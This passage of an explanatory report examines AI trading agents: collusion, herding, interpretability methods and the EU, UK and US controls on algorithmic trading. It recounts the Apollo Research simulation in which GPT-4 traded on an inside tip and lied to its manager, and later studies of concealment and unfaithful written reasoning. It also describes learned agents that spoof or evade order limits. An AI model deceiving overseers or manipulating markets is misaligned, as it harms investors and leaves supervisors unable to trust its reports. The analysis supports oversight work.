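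Most of the experiments also had only two speculators. Dou and colleagues tried up to nine and found that larger groups generally captured less of the gap between competitive and cartel profits. But that gap widens as the group grows. By the same formulas as before, a cartel of nine would earn nearly 2.8 times as much as nine competitors. Capturing a tenth of that gap would raise profits by 18%, more than the two agents gained, so a low Δ in a large group may still be harmful.

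Goldstein argues that the results should carry over to real markets better than those of experiments on people, because an agent cannot tell a laboratory from the real world. That is true of a Q-learning table, but it doesn't settle whether the results carry over, because an agent's strategy also depends on the market in which it learns, and the researchers designed that market. Dou and colleagues describe the first study as qualitative and as a proof of concept.

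### Market makers and language models

Other simulations make it less likely that the result is peculiar to one market. Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo trained Q-learning agents as market makers. The agents learned to protect themselves against better-informed customers, but they also charged more than the competitive price. The excess fell as the number of market makers rose. Unlike the speculators, these agents had no memory of past prices, so they could not have used price triggers.

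Human market makers offer a comparison from real data. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. The US Justice Department later collected recordings of dealers pressing others to respect the convention. The case fits Goldstein's view that people usually need to communicate to sustain collusion. Supervisors could look for phone calls in that case, but learning agents might leave nothing similar to find. (Whether collusion without communication breaks the law is a question for a later section.)

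Agents built on language models might not need long training, because they start with extensive knowledge of markets and strategy. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that such agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level in a simulated retail market, although nobody had told them to collude. This weakens the objection about training time, but setting a retail price is simpler than trading.

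Language models have produced bubbles in simulated asset markets without anything like a trigger strategy. Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested fourteen models in *Dissecting AI Trading*. In most of the set-ups described, 20 copies of one model traded with each other, while mixed markets had 12 copies of each of two models. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and the market ran for 20 periods after three practice rounds.

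Each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, an average of 0.7. Cash earned 5% interest, so a share was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 throughout. The agents knew the dividend probabilities, but they expected recent price rises to continue and traded on that expectation. In some markets the price rose well above 14. During these bubbles, the agents wrote in their reasoning about chasing momentum and "riding the bubble".

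This could happen without coordination, as long as the agents made similar mistakes at similar times. Ouyang and Sui could make the bubbles smaller with instructions that discouraged those mistakes, or larger with instructions that encouraged them. In 2025 Henning and colleagues found that language models were less prone to bubbles than people in the same type of market. So language models do not always destabilise a market, and the choice of model and instructions may matter a great deal.

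### Val, Flo and the danger of similar models

Agents can harm a market by herding, or making similar trades at the same time, even if they all lose money as a result. In 2024, Hall described one way this could happen, using Val, the imaginary network that buys cheap assets and sells expensive ones. If Val beats human traders, investors will move money to Val and its imitators, and many human traders will leave. Hall had seen this happen in the race to trade on economic news, where people used to compete by hand but no longer can.

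Prices would probably be more accurate in normal times. But as more money follows one strategy, each trade earns less, and funds may borrow more to keep up their returns. Suppose the profit on each euro of assets falls from 1% to 0.5%. To earn 10% on its own money, a fund must now hold assets worth 20 times that money instead of 10 times. A 5% fall in those assets would then wipe out all of the fund's own money instead of half of it. Hall compared this to the 1990s, when many firms copied LTCM's methods before its near-collapse.

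Hall's other imaginary network, Flo, predicts what other traders will do instead of estimating what assets are worth. Flo might learn that it makes its largest profits when markets are unstable. It would then have an incentive to worsen a shock, for example by selling when it predicts that others will be forced to sell. People might not notice on an ordinary day, because the behaviour would appear only in a crisis. Flo could also learn to collude with similar networks, as in Dou and colleagues' simulations.

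A market full of Vals could become fragile even if each traded honestly and none reacted to the others, whereas a single large Flo could do harm even if everyone else used different methods. Hall presented both as thought experiments about future programs, not existing ones.

Hall said in November 2026 that autonomous agents could threaten the supply of liquidity, and also warned about collusion and volatility, as Jakubowski reported. The same month, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that many agents responding to similar information or interacting across firms could amplify volatility and pressure on liquidity, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, had given a similar warning in June and said that new rules might be necessary, as Constantin reported in *Bank of England’s Breeden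 warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). None of these official judgements is a report that this has already happened.

### Is there evidence of herding?

There are fairly strong theoretical reasons to expect herding. Danielsson (2024) used a game-theoretic model to argue that AI would make crises faster and more severe, partly because firms would rely on the same data and react very quickly. One trader's selling can also give others more reason to sell, or even force them to.

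Suppose ten funds each sell if the price falls by 5%, and each fund's selling lowers the price by another percentage point. If bad news lowers the price by 5%, all ten sell and the total fall is 15%. If their limits are instead 5%, 7%, 9% and so on, only one fund sells and the fall stops at 6%. In this example, similar risk limits are enough to cause the larger fall, whether or not the funds use the same forecasting model. Hall also gave similar risk limits as a possible cause of correlated selling.

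People may also find it harder to judge what a price movement means. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) argues that people may be unable to anticipate the agents, even though the agents can learn how people think. If a price falls, a human investor may not know whether the agents have found bad news or are reacting to one another, and so may sell to be safe or be too cautious to buy. This effect is hypothetical, and its size is unknown.

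There are also reasons to expect agents to trade differently from one another. Hall noted that networks with different training data, settings and time horizons might be as diverse as human traders. Hall thought AI might increase diversity at first, but expected it to reduce diversity later as firms settled on the best design. Goldstein adds that people will probably keep trading because they have information that the agents lack. Firms also have a commercial reason to differ, since copying a popular strategy usually earns less.

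In simulations, the type of agent makes a large difference. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) published an interview about an experiment in which agents decided whether to withdraw money from an investment fund. Q-learning agents tended to move together, and often all withdrew too early. Language models overreacted less, but their collective behaviour was harder to predict. A market with several kinds of agent might therefore be safer than one with a single kind, although this experiment alone doesn't establish that.

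Conventional trading programs have already herded in real markets. In August 2007 several quantitative share funds suffered large losses within a few days, probably because some were selling shares that the others also held. Hall also pointed to flash crashes, in which fast trading programs have driven prices down by reacting to one another's selling. These cases show that automated strategies can amplify a fall, but not whether learned strategies would be more alike than the ones they replace.

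*AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement* (Meng and Chen, 2026) is the most direct study of this question. It uses American regulatory filings to test whether the returns of funds whose advisers disclose using AI move together more than those of other funds. They moved together slightly less, but the difference could have been chance. The AI-disclosing funds seemed to sell more of the same assets during market stress, but those estimates were imprecise and also inconclusive.

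The results also depended on how Meng and Chen classified the disclosures. A language model applying the same rule often disagreed with the original labels, with agreement of 0.342 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the language model's labels, the finding that returns moved together less became statistically significant. Advisers may also disclose AI that they use only to write reports, or trade with AI every day without mentioning it.

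The study is therefore weak evidence against herding, and even weaker evidence about whether firms share a model. Goldstein says researchers face the same obstacle in testing for collusion, because they don't know which traders use which algorithms. Meng and Chen suggest that supervisors could test for herding directly if they recorded when each firm started using a model, where the model came from, which decisions it influenced and when people overrode it.

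## Can anyone find out why such a model trades as it does?

Researchers can often find out which inputs moved a model's forecast, and they can sometimes replace the model with a formula a person can read. They can rarely show that an explanation covers everything the model would do. Agents built on language models generate explanations of their trades in plain English, but those explanations may be incomplete or false.

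### Dividing the credit among the inputs

A popular method adapts an idea that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The inputs are the team, and the winnings are the model's forecast or profit. The method adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much the result changes when each one joins, and averages those changes over every possible order:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\right]$$

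Here φ is the credit that input j receives, n is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs without j, and v(S) is the result when the model has only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

Take two signals, A and B, that earn nothing alone and 10 together. If A joins first, it adds 0 and B then adds 10. If B joins first, the amounts are reversed. Each signal gets an average credit of 5, exactly as it would if it earned 5 by itself:

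| Signals available | Profit if they work only together | Profit if they work separately |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 0 | 5 |
| Only B | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley credit for each | 5 | 5 |

A manager who saw only the credits might drop signal A expecting to lose 5, but instead lose all 10. Subtracting the two separate profits from the joint profit reveals the interaction, which is 10 in the first case and 0 in the second. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) examines interactions separately for this kind of reason. It also warns that standard importance scores measure how much an input matters to the model's fit, but not whether it helps the investor.

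To use the formula, researchers must also decide what it means for an input to be absent. A network needs a value for every input, so they replace the absent one with values from other moments. Suppose a model's forecast is twice the order-book imbalance over the last ten microseconds. The model has a second input, the imbalance over the last twenty microseconds, which is nearly always the same as the first, but the forecast doesn't depend on it. Both imbalances are now 1, and both average 0.

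If researchers fill gaps with random past values, the first input gets a credit of 2 and the second gets 0. If they fill gaps with values that are likely given the other input, each gets 1, although the model never uses the second. Random values show which inputs the model uses, but they also give it combinations that rarely occur in a market. Filling gaps with likely values shows which inputs carry the information, even if the model ignores some of them.

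The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists correlated inputs and the choice of the value function v among the main weaknesses of Shapley values. Both should matter a great deal in trading, because the Dutch firms' models used many variations of the same measurement.

The credits can also take too much computation to calculate exactly. Forty inputs form about 1.1 trillion groups, so researchers approximate the credits for most neural networks. Exact calculation is fast for models made of decision trees. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) used such a calculation and repeatedly found the same few inputs to be the most influential across different assets. That stability suggests the rankings were not just noise, though a stable ranking can still hide an interaction.

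### Replacing the network with something readable

Researchers can also train a simple model, called a surrogate, to imitate the network's outputs. The surrogate's fidelity is the degree to which its outputs agree with the network's. High average fidelity can be misleading, because a surrogate that matches the network on 99% of a million decisions still differs on 10,000, and all of those could fall in one volatile hour.

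Another option is to imitate the network only near one case. The two-node network described earlier forecast a rise when price direction and volume "matched". A little more volume raises its output after a price rise on high volume, but lowers it after a fall on low volume. A straight line fitted near either case is therefore accurate there and wrong about the other. *Shapley-based Structural Analysis of Neural Calibration for Stochastic Volatility Models* (2026) explains that KernelSHAP, a common way to approximate Shapley values, also fits a weighted linear model to a network's outputs.

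The most encouraging result comes from *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics*, by Naviglio and Lillo (2026). They trained a network with about 9,000 weights to forecast the next price change and the next trade from the last 20 of each. The data covered ten Nasdaq shares in June 2024, with half used for training and half for testing. Approximate Shapley values showed that the network relied mostly on the latest trade and the price change that came with it.

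Naviglio and Lillo then wrote a formula with the same pattern:

$$\text{forecast} = \alpha + A\tanh(\beta v) + \text{sign}(v)\,\left[\,C - D\tanh(\lambda |r|)\,\right]$$

The volume of the latest trade, v, is positive for a purchase and negative for a sale, and r is the latest price change. Tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so a very large purchase raises the forecast only slightly more than a large one. If the trade did not move the price, the bracket equals C and the formula predicts that the price will move in the direction of the trade. If the price has already moved a lot, the bracket turns negative (because D is larger than C) and weakens or reverses that prediction.

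The formula has only six numbers to fit. These are some of the results for price changes, measured by R², the share of the variation that a forecast explains:

| Share | Linear model | Network | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 0.049 | 0.059 | 0.093 |
| Nvidia | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| Apple | 0.064 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Tesla | 0.043 | 0.091 | 0.083 |

The formula beat the linear model on all ten shares and the network on seven. These figures measure how well the formula forecasts the market, not how closely it imitates the network. For Bank of America, it forecasts so much better than the network that the two must often disagree. This disagreement matters a great deal if the firm keeps trading on the network and shows the formula to its compliance staff, but not if the firm discards the network and trades on the formula.

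Naviglio and Lillo also compared the network's responses with averages taken directly from the data. The main patterns appeared in both, although the network seemed to exaggerate some of them. They caution that the credits explain the model and are not causal effects. For example, purchases and price rises may both follow from the same news.

A firm can also choose a readable model from the start, such as a short decision tree or a formula with a few terms. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 for using such models in high-stakes decisions, partly because an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would make that model unnecessary. Readable models are sometimes less accurate, as with Apple and Tesla.

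### Changing one input

A counterfactual test changes an input and runs the model again. If a program bought shares because its forecast was €100.03, a developer can reduce the number of shares that traders are waiting to buy until the program no longer buys. The result is exact for that one case because the test uses the model itself, not an imitation of it.

Changing inputs one at a time can still mislead. Suppose a model buys when either of two nearly identical signals is high, and both are high. Changing either one alone makes no difference, so both look irrelevant, yet the model would not have bought if both had been low. In the earlier example of signals that work only together, removing either one eliminates the entire profit of 10, so the two losses add up to 20, twice the total profit.

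Researchers can instead look for the smallest set of inputs that is sufficient, meaning that the output stays about the same as long as those inputs do. Either of the two identical signals is sufficient on its own. *Shapley-based Structural Analysis* treats sufficiency and ordinary Shapley credits as different kinds of explanation that are both useful.

The altered order book also has to be realistic. In a real market, cancelling 5,000 shares at the best bid would lead other traders to change their orders within microseconds, but a simple test leaves the rest of the book unchanged. *TradeTrap* (2025) applies a broader version of the test to whole agents built on language models. It disturbs their inputs and compares their reasoning, actions and portfolio value with those from an undisturbed run. Such agents can behave differently even with identical inputs, so a convincing test needs many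 runs both with and without the disturbance.

### Looking inside the network

Other researchers study the numbers that pass between a network's layers. Their main tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites each layer's numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. A researcher looks at the cases where a feature is most active, guesses what it represents, then switches it off to see whether the output changes.

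Most of this work has been on language models, but *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) applied the tool to Chronos, a general forecasting network from Amazon. Early layers held features for simple frequencies, while features in the middle layers detected changes in the data and were critical to the forecasts.

A feature that detects a sudden jump in price doesn't show why the model expects the jump to continue, so finding such a feature doesn't explain a trade. *TSAE* (2026) points out that standard sparse autoencoders were not designed for data ordered in time, and that researchers also need to test whether the features they find affect the forecast.

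The tool can also produce features that seem meaningful but are not. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) cites work by Heap and colleagues, who obtained features that looked interpretable from untrained networks with random weights. A plausible label for a feature is therefore weak evidence. Switching the feature off, or comparing the results with those from an untrained network, gives much better evidence.

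### When the agent gives its own reasons

A language model can write down its reasons for a trade. The best-known warning against relying on such explanations is a simulation that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, presented in November 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 played Alpha, a trader at a fictional firm in financial trouble, and received a tip about an unannounced merger. *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023) reports that Alpha at first considered the trade too risky.

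After more messages about the firm's troubles, Alpha reasoned that doing nothing was riskier than trading on the tip, and bought the shares. It told its manager that it had used market information and internal discussion. The BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers* reported that Alpha denied using inside information when the manager asked. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said his team had to search for a scenario like this and that the behaviour was more of an accident than a plot.

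Alpha's report to its manager was false, but its private reasoning revealed the truth, so a firm that kept only the report would have learned much less than one that also kept the reasoning.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, returned to the scenario with two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and measured how strongly each favoured an answer that concealed the tip. On average, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when the manager did not already know about the tip. The difference depended heavily on how the question was worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones.

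So the models were more inclined to conceal the tip when concealment could work. Shkolnikov argues that this doesn't show that a model has deceptive aims of its own, because the prompt supplied the role and the pressure. Shkolnikov makes the same criticism of the 2023 simulation. The criticism is fair as a point about what goes on in the model, but it wouldn't much help a firm whose agent had misled its compliance staff.

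In another experiment, Shkolnikov told the models to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same transcript at that point, so no run had yet made a choice of its own. The models later named an option anyway and gave explanations that fitted it. When the transcript already contained a choice and a reason for it, the models reported that reason. If a firm asks an agent on Friday why it bought shares on Monday, the agent may therefore give a reason it composed on Friday, unless the firm kept the agent's reasoning from Monday.

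*Agentic Trading* (2026) recommends tying every explanation to a tamper-proof record of the order and of the market at that moment. An auditor could then check whether the spread was as wide as stated in the agent's explanation, but could not tell from the record whether the wide spread was the reason for the trade.

Reasoning written before a trade is better evidence, but it can also leave things out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models often followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. It also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model cannot do the task without it. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers found that the model DeepSeek-R1, when solving logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Logic puzzles may be a poor guide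 to trading, but if the pattern carried over, an agent might well leave a profitable inside tip out of its written reasoning.

However, Ouyang and Sui conclude that an agent's written reasoning drives its trading. In their simulated asset markets, agents whose reasoning leaned towards buying were significantly more likely to place buy orders. This correlation alone doesn't prove their conclusion, since an earlier leaning in the model could produce both the reasoning and the order. Editing the reasoning and checking whether the order changes would be a more direct test. Unlike Ouyang and Sui's paper, *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) treats its traders' reasoning as only suggestive.

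An agent can also give its real reason and still be wrong. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), trained agents scored 90–99% on a measure of faithfulness, but an agent sometimes accepted a claim of scarcity the other side had invented and cited it as the reason for its decision. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) describes a model that argued for each company in a pair separately and missed that their share prices moved together. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found recurring errors in the reasoning behind models' investment advice.

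Even asking a model for a reason can change its decision. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), most models made more rational choices about risk when they had to add a one-sentence explanation, and often less rational ones when they had to write out the mathematics instead. If a firm tests an agent without explanations and then requires them in live trading, the tests may not show how the agent will trade.

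Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, partly because they can do more reasoning without writing it down. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are already weakening.

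### One explanation, many models

Hall pointed out that any simplified explanation can fit many networks that differ in subtle ways, just as credits of 5 and 5 fit both pairs of signals in the first table. A manager who has approved the explanation doesn't know which of those networks is running.

Hall concludes that managers need to understand a model more deeply than a simplified account allows. If the model causes harm by departing from that account, the manager is still responsible, because they chose the complex model when they could have used the simpler one.

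Naviglio and Lillo's results illustrate that choice. For Bank of America, a six-number formula forecast better than the network, so a manager would struggle to justify using the network. For Apple, the network raised R² from 0.086 to 0.095. In Hall's view, a manager who wants that extra accuracy must also accept responsibility for whatever else the network does differently.

The argument is convincing about responsibility but less so about understanding. If no available method provides the deeper understanding Hall asks for, the requirement either rules out deep networks or has to mean something other than explanation. Hall seems to accept the second reading, at least in part, since Hall also calls for extensive testing, stop limits and a kill switch in the same speech. Simple models can fail badly too, as LTCM's did, so a manager who picks one is still responsible for it.

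The rival view is that tested behaviour matters more than explanation. Firms have always employed human traders without knowing what happens in their brains, and people's stated reasons are not always accurate. A network is in some ways easier to test than a person, because a firm can copy it, run it through a million situations overnight, and replay the exact moment before a bad trade. Some tests do not require an explanation of the model's reasoning. For example, *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that delaying the decisions of language-model agents made their results worse, which suggests that the agents were responding to current market conditions rather than trading at random.

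But testing can miss rare failures. If a model sends no harmful order in n independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After a million clean tests, the rate could therefore be as high as about three per million, or 30 harmful orders a day for a firm that sends ten million. This bound holds only if live trading resembles the tests, and an agent that can recognise a test may behave differently in live trading.

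The comparison with human traders is weakest here. A manager can usually assume that a trader who behaves sensibly in a thousand situations will behave sensibly in a slightly different one, but a tiny change in the input can reverse a network's output. *TrustTrade* (2026) warns that small input changes can also lead agents built on language models to make unstable decisions that are hard to reproduce. Human traders also know that they could lose their jobs or go to prison.

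Behavioural tests are probably better evidence than explanations for deciding whether to let a model trade, because they examine the model itself and not a simplified version of it. Explanations are more useful for deciding what to test and for working out afterwards what went wrong, including when a case reaches court. For example, Naviglio and Lillo's formula predicts that buying pressure will fade or reverse after a large price move. A tester could feed the network a series of large purchases that each push up the price. If the network kept forecasting further rises, the firm would learn before risking any money that the explanation did not match the model.

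## How can a firm control a model it cannot explain?

A firm can limit what an opaque model does without knowing why the model does it. It can test the model before release, cap its orders, positions and losses, monitor its trading and switch it off. Rules in the EU, the UK and the US already require most of these steps for all trading algorithms, including hand-written ones. The steps work well when a model fails obviously, such as by sending far too many orders, but are much less effective when it earns steady profits from small manipulative orders or has changed since its last test.

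### The rules in force

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and trading venues, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective systems and risk controls (Article 17). Their systems must have enough capacity, stay within suitable trading limits and not contribute to a disorderly market. The European Commission's RTS 6 sets out the detailed requirements.

In February 2026, ESMA issued a briefing to national supervisors on how to interpret these rules. The briefing is not binding, and firms that depart from it do not have to explain why, but it can still affect them in practice if national supervisors apply it. The Dutch supervisor, the AFM, is building the briefing into its own supervision and expects firms to keep their algorithms explainable and auditable, according to its *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026).

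ESMA points out that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. The EU's AI Act does, but its strictest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses that does not currently include algorithmic trading. The list is reviewed every year, so this could change. A trading system that deals directly with the public may still have to meet the Act's lighter transparency duties.

The main US rule is the SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which applies to brokers with access to an exchange. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a broker's controls must block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

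The American rule has no detailed testing procedure like the one in RTS 6. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, covers some of the same points in guidance from 2015. Its recommendations include a short description of each strategy, so that compliance staff can understand what an algorithm is meant to do without reading its code. In 2024 FINRA reminded brokers that its rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology.

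None of these rules expressly bans an opaque model. A compliance officer could arguably gain the general understanding that RTS 6 requires by knowing the model's inputs, its reward function, the orders it can send and the limits on them, without knowing the reason for any single order. In its briefing, ESMA also expects a firm to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions, which a firm using a deep neural network would struggle to do in full. The briefing gives a supervisor grounds to question such a firm closely, but not to ban its model.

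### Writing down what the model is meant to do

RTS 6 requires firms to check that a strategy does nothing unintended. A tester can do this for a hand-written strategy by comparing the program's behaviour with the rule its author had in mind. But the developers of a learned strategy may have intended only a high reward, which an agent can earn by spoofing.

The firm therefore has to state separately what it intends the model to do, preferably in terms it can measure. It might specify that the model trades only five named shares, never holds more than 10,000 of any of them, and does not repeatedly cancel large buy orders just after selling. A tester can check these statements against millions of simulated orders without having to explain the model. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money, many of which already kept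 an inventory describing each algorithm's intended behaviour and naming its owner.

The firm must run these tests in an environment separate from its live systems. It must also carry out conformance tests, which check that the algorithm communicates correctly with the venue and handles the venue's data properly. A person chosen by senior management then has to authorise the release.

To simulate stress, some of the ten firms invented scenarios, some replayed past crises and some did both. A few firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions. Because recorded prices do not react to new orders, a replay can show how an agent would have responded to a crash, but not whether the agent would have made the crash worse.

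The FCA also found that some firms concentrated on whether an algorithm worked and left misconduct mostly to surveillance after trading. This is a poor sequence for an agent trained on profit, which may have learned to manipulate prices before it sends its first real order. (Developers can also discourage abuse during training, as Byrd tried to do.)

RTS 6 also requires an annual stress test. The firm must run its systems at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume it reached in the past six months. Passing shows that the computers can handle the load, but gives little evidence that the model would trade sensibly in a panic. RTS 6 leaves the firm largely free to choose the scenarios for testing that behaviour.

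The testing rules do not cover a program that only picks investments and leaves people to carry out the trades manually. An opaque model could therefore choose a fund's entire portfolio without going through these tests. Such a model is less likely to disrupt a market within seconds, but it could still lose a great deal of money.

If the model comes from a supplier, ESMA expects the buyer to be able to suspend or stop it without the supplier's consent. The buyer also has to take an active part in setting order limits, so that they reflect its own risk appetite. The FCA found that firms using outside algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations, and that some had a poor understanding of how the supplier had developed the algorithms.

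### Starting small

Before release, the firm must set limits on the number of assets the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it uses. The European Commission says the aim is a cautious start with closer monitoring than usual. Several of the ten firms began with small pilot trades and examined them closely. Many also fully reviewed an algorithm that had run for years in one market before using it in another.

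Starting with small orders limits the damage from a bad model, but the results can be misleading. Suppose an agent behaves well for a month with orders of 100 shares, and the firm then allows orders of 10,000. The larger orders move the price and change the order book, which the agent observes before choosing its next order. The agent is then reacting to conditions that did not exist during the first month. A firm can reduce this risk by raising the limit in several steps and repeating its tests at each one.

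### Two programs, one set of limits

RTS 6 requires pre-trade limits on the price, value and size of each order, on the number of messages to the venue, and on how often a strategy can repeat itself. The firm also has to set limits on market and credit risk. The FCA found that all ten firms in its review had adequate pre-trade controls.

Two hypothetical faulty programs, both trading a share priced at about €100, show what such controls catch. The first has a bug that prevents it from detecting when its orders have filled, so it keeps sending the same order, 200 times a second, to buy 500 shares at up to €100.05.

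The second program has learned to spoof as in the earlier example, but with four fake buy orders of 200 shares each instead of one large order. It sells its 100 shares at €100.01 instead of €99.99 and cancels the four orders. Ten seconds later it does the reverse, using fake sell orders to buy 100 shares at €99.99. The limits here are invented:

| Control | Limit | Runaway program | Spoofing program |
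|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Within 2% of the mid-price | Passes | Passes |
| Size of one order | 1,000 shares | 500: passes | 200: passes |
| Messages | 50 per second | Reaches the limit after 0.25 seconds | At most 5 per second: passes |
| Position, including unfilled orders | 10,000 shares | Reaches the limit after 0.1 seconds | At most 900: passes |

Every order from the runaway program looks normal on its own, so only the limits on its total activity can stop it. It reaches the position limit after 20 orders, when it holds shares worth about €1 million. A message limit that only blocked the excess messages would still let it buy 25,000 shares every second. This is one reason RTS 6 also requires a control that disables the system after a set number of repetitions, until a designated staff member turns it back on.

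The spoofing program passes every check and earns €2 every 20 seconds, or €3,060 in a trading day of eight and a half hours. A loss limit would not stop it, because it is making money. A limit of four messages a second would catch it, but would also block an honest market maker that updates its quotes more often. If the program were still learning, it might start spreading out its cancellations to stay under the limit.

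RTS 6 relies on a separate surveillance system to catch this kind of trading. The system checks all of the firm's orders for signs of manipulation, but it only has to produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, so the program could spoof for a whole day before anyone investigated. The FCA found that some firms had invested too little in surveillance, and that some had only a few employees to handle a large number of alerts.

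Many opaque models, like those of the Dutch firms, supply forecasts to conventional code rather than sending orders themselves. When firms set their limits, ESMA wants them to consider the full range of forecasts such a model could produce. Suppose hand-written code buys 100 shares for every cent by which the forecast exceeds the current price of €100. A forecast of €100.10 leads to an order for 1,000 shares, while a wild forecast of €110 leads to one for 100,000. The code is readable and correct in both cases, but only a limit on order size prevents the second order.

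### Watching the model and switching it off

While an algorithm trades, the trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor it in real time. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Without an automatic limit, the runaway program could send 1,000 orders in that time, totalling 500,000 shares worth about €50 million. Human monitoring can therefore only supplement the automatic controls.

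If an opaque model suddenly starts selling, staff will rarely have time to find out whether it has malfunctioned or detected real trouble. A firm can therefore set limits beforehand for stopping the model, such as a loss of €100,000 or ten times the usual number of cancellations. These limits will sometimes stop a model that was right. If many firms set similar limits, they could also withdraw from the market together.

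The firm must have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every venue. RTS 6 requires the firm to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that a selective shutdown is possible. Compliance staff must at all times have direct access to the kill switch or be able to reach someone who does.

A kill switch cancels orders but does not undo trades. Suppose a model buys 10,000 shares on one venue to sell at a slightly higher price on another. If the firm stops the model after 4,000 have been sold, it still owns 6,000 shares worth €600,000, and a 2% price fall would cost it €12,000. RTS 6 requires a way to manage the remaining positions and to shut down without causing disorder. If the model is opaque, nobody may know what it would have done with those positions, so the firm needs a simple fallback, such as a person or a conventional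 program that sells them gradually.

These duties are old, but firms still fall short of them. Jakubowski (2026), in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*, reported in November that the FCA had told wholesale banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls after failures led to unnoticed gaps in monitoring and unintended positions.

### When the model keeps learning

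RTS 6 requires a firm to apply its testing methods again before any substantial update of an algorithm. A designated person must review every material change before it goes live, and the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. These rules suit a program that people rewrite every few months better than a model that retrains every night, or one that learns from each trade and may change thousands of times in a morning.

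ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. It says a firm should consider new tests after certain changes, including the retraining of machine-learning components. It also warns that small recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

Suppose a firm checks its model's orders in 10,000 market situations after each update, and retests the model in full if more than 5% of the orders change. If each nightly update changes 50 orders, or 0.5%, none triggers a full test. After 60 updates, the model's orders could differ from the tested version's in as many as 3,000 situations, or 30%.

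The firm can fix this by comparing each new version with the last fully tested one instead of yesterday's. In the example, the total could then reach 5% after only ten updates. But the comparison covers only the situations on the list, so an update that changed only the model's behaviour in a crash would go unnoticed if the list contained no crashes.

The safest solution is to freeze the model. The firm trains a copy away from the market, tests it, releases it with fixed weights, and treats each retrained version as a new release. But the model is then always somewhat out of date. This may matter little for the order-book patterns that Sirignano and Cont found, since their networks stayed accurate for more than a year. It could be costly where rivals quickly copy a signal.

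A firm could also let the model keep learning but restrict its output, much as Nasdaq's model can only set a waiting time within a fixed range. Or it could run all of its tests automatically before each update. Automated tests would be fast enough, but a person still has to review material changes, so a firm could hardly comply if its model's behaviour changed significantly several times an hour.

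Some firms might argue that they approved the learning procedure once, and that later changes to the weights are not changes to the software. The text of RTS 6 leaves some room for this argument, because its record-keeping duty concerns material changes "made to the software". ESMA's definition leaves much less, because it depends on how the algorithm behaves. That definition fits the purpose of the rules better, since new weights can change a model's trading as much as new code can.

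An agent that learns in a live market may explore by sending some orders at random. With an exploration rate of 1%, an agent that sends 100,000 orders a day sends about 1,000 random ones. A firm can turn exploration off, but the agent may then never correct an estimate that undervalues an action.

The FCA found that most of the ten firms had a clear definition of a material change, although a few had not documented one. Some firms also checked whether staff had wrongly classed a change as minor.

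### The annual review, and the end of a model's life

Every year, the firm must assess its algorithms, its controls and its compliance with RTS 6. The risk function writes the report, internal audit checks it and senior management approves it. ESMA wants supervisors to look at how these reports cover AI. The AFM announced in April 2026 that it would request the reports of some firms and banks in the third quarter.

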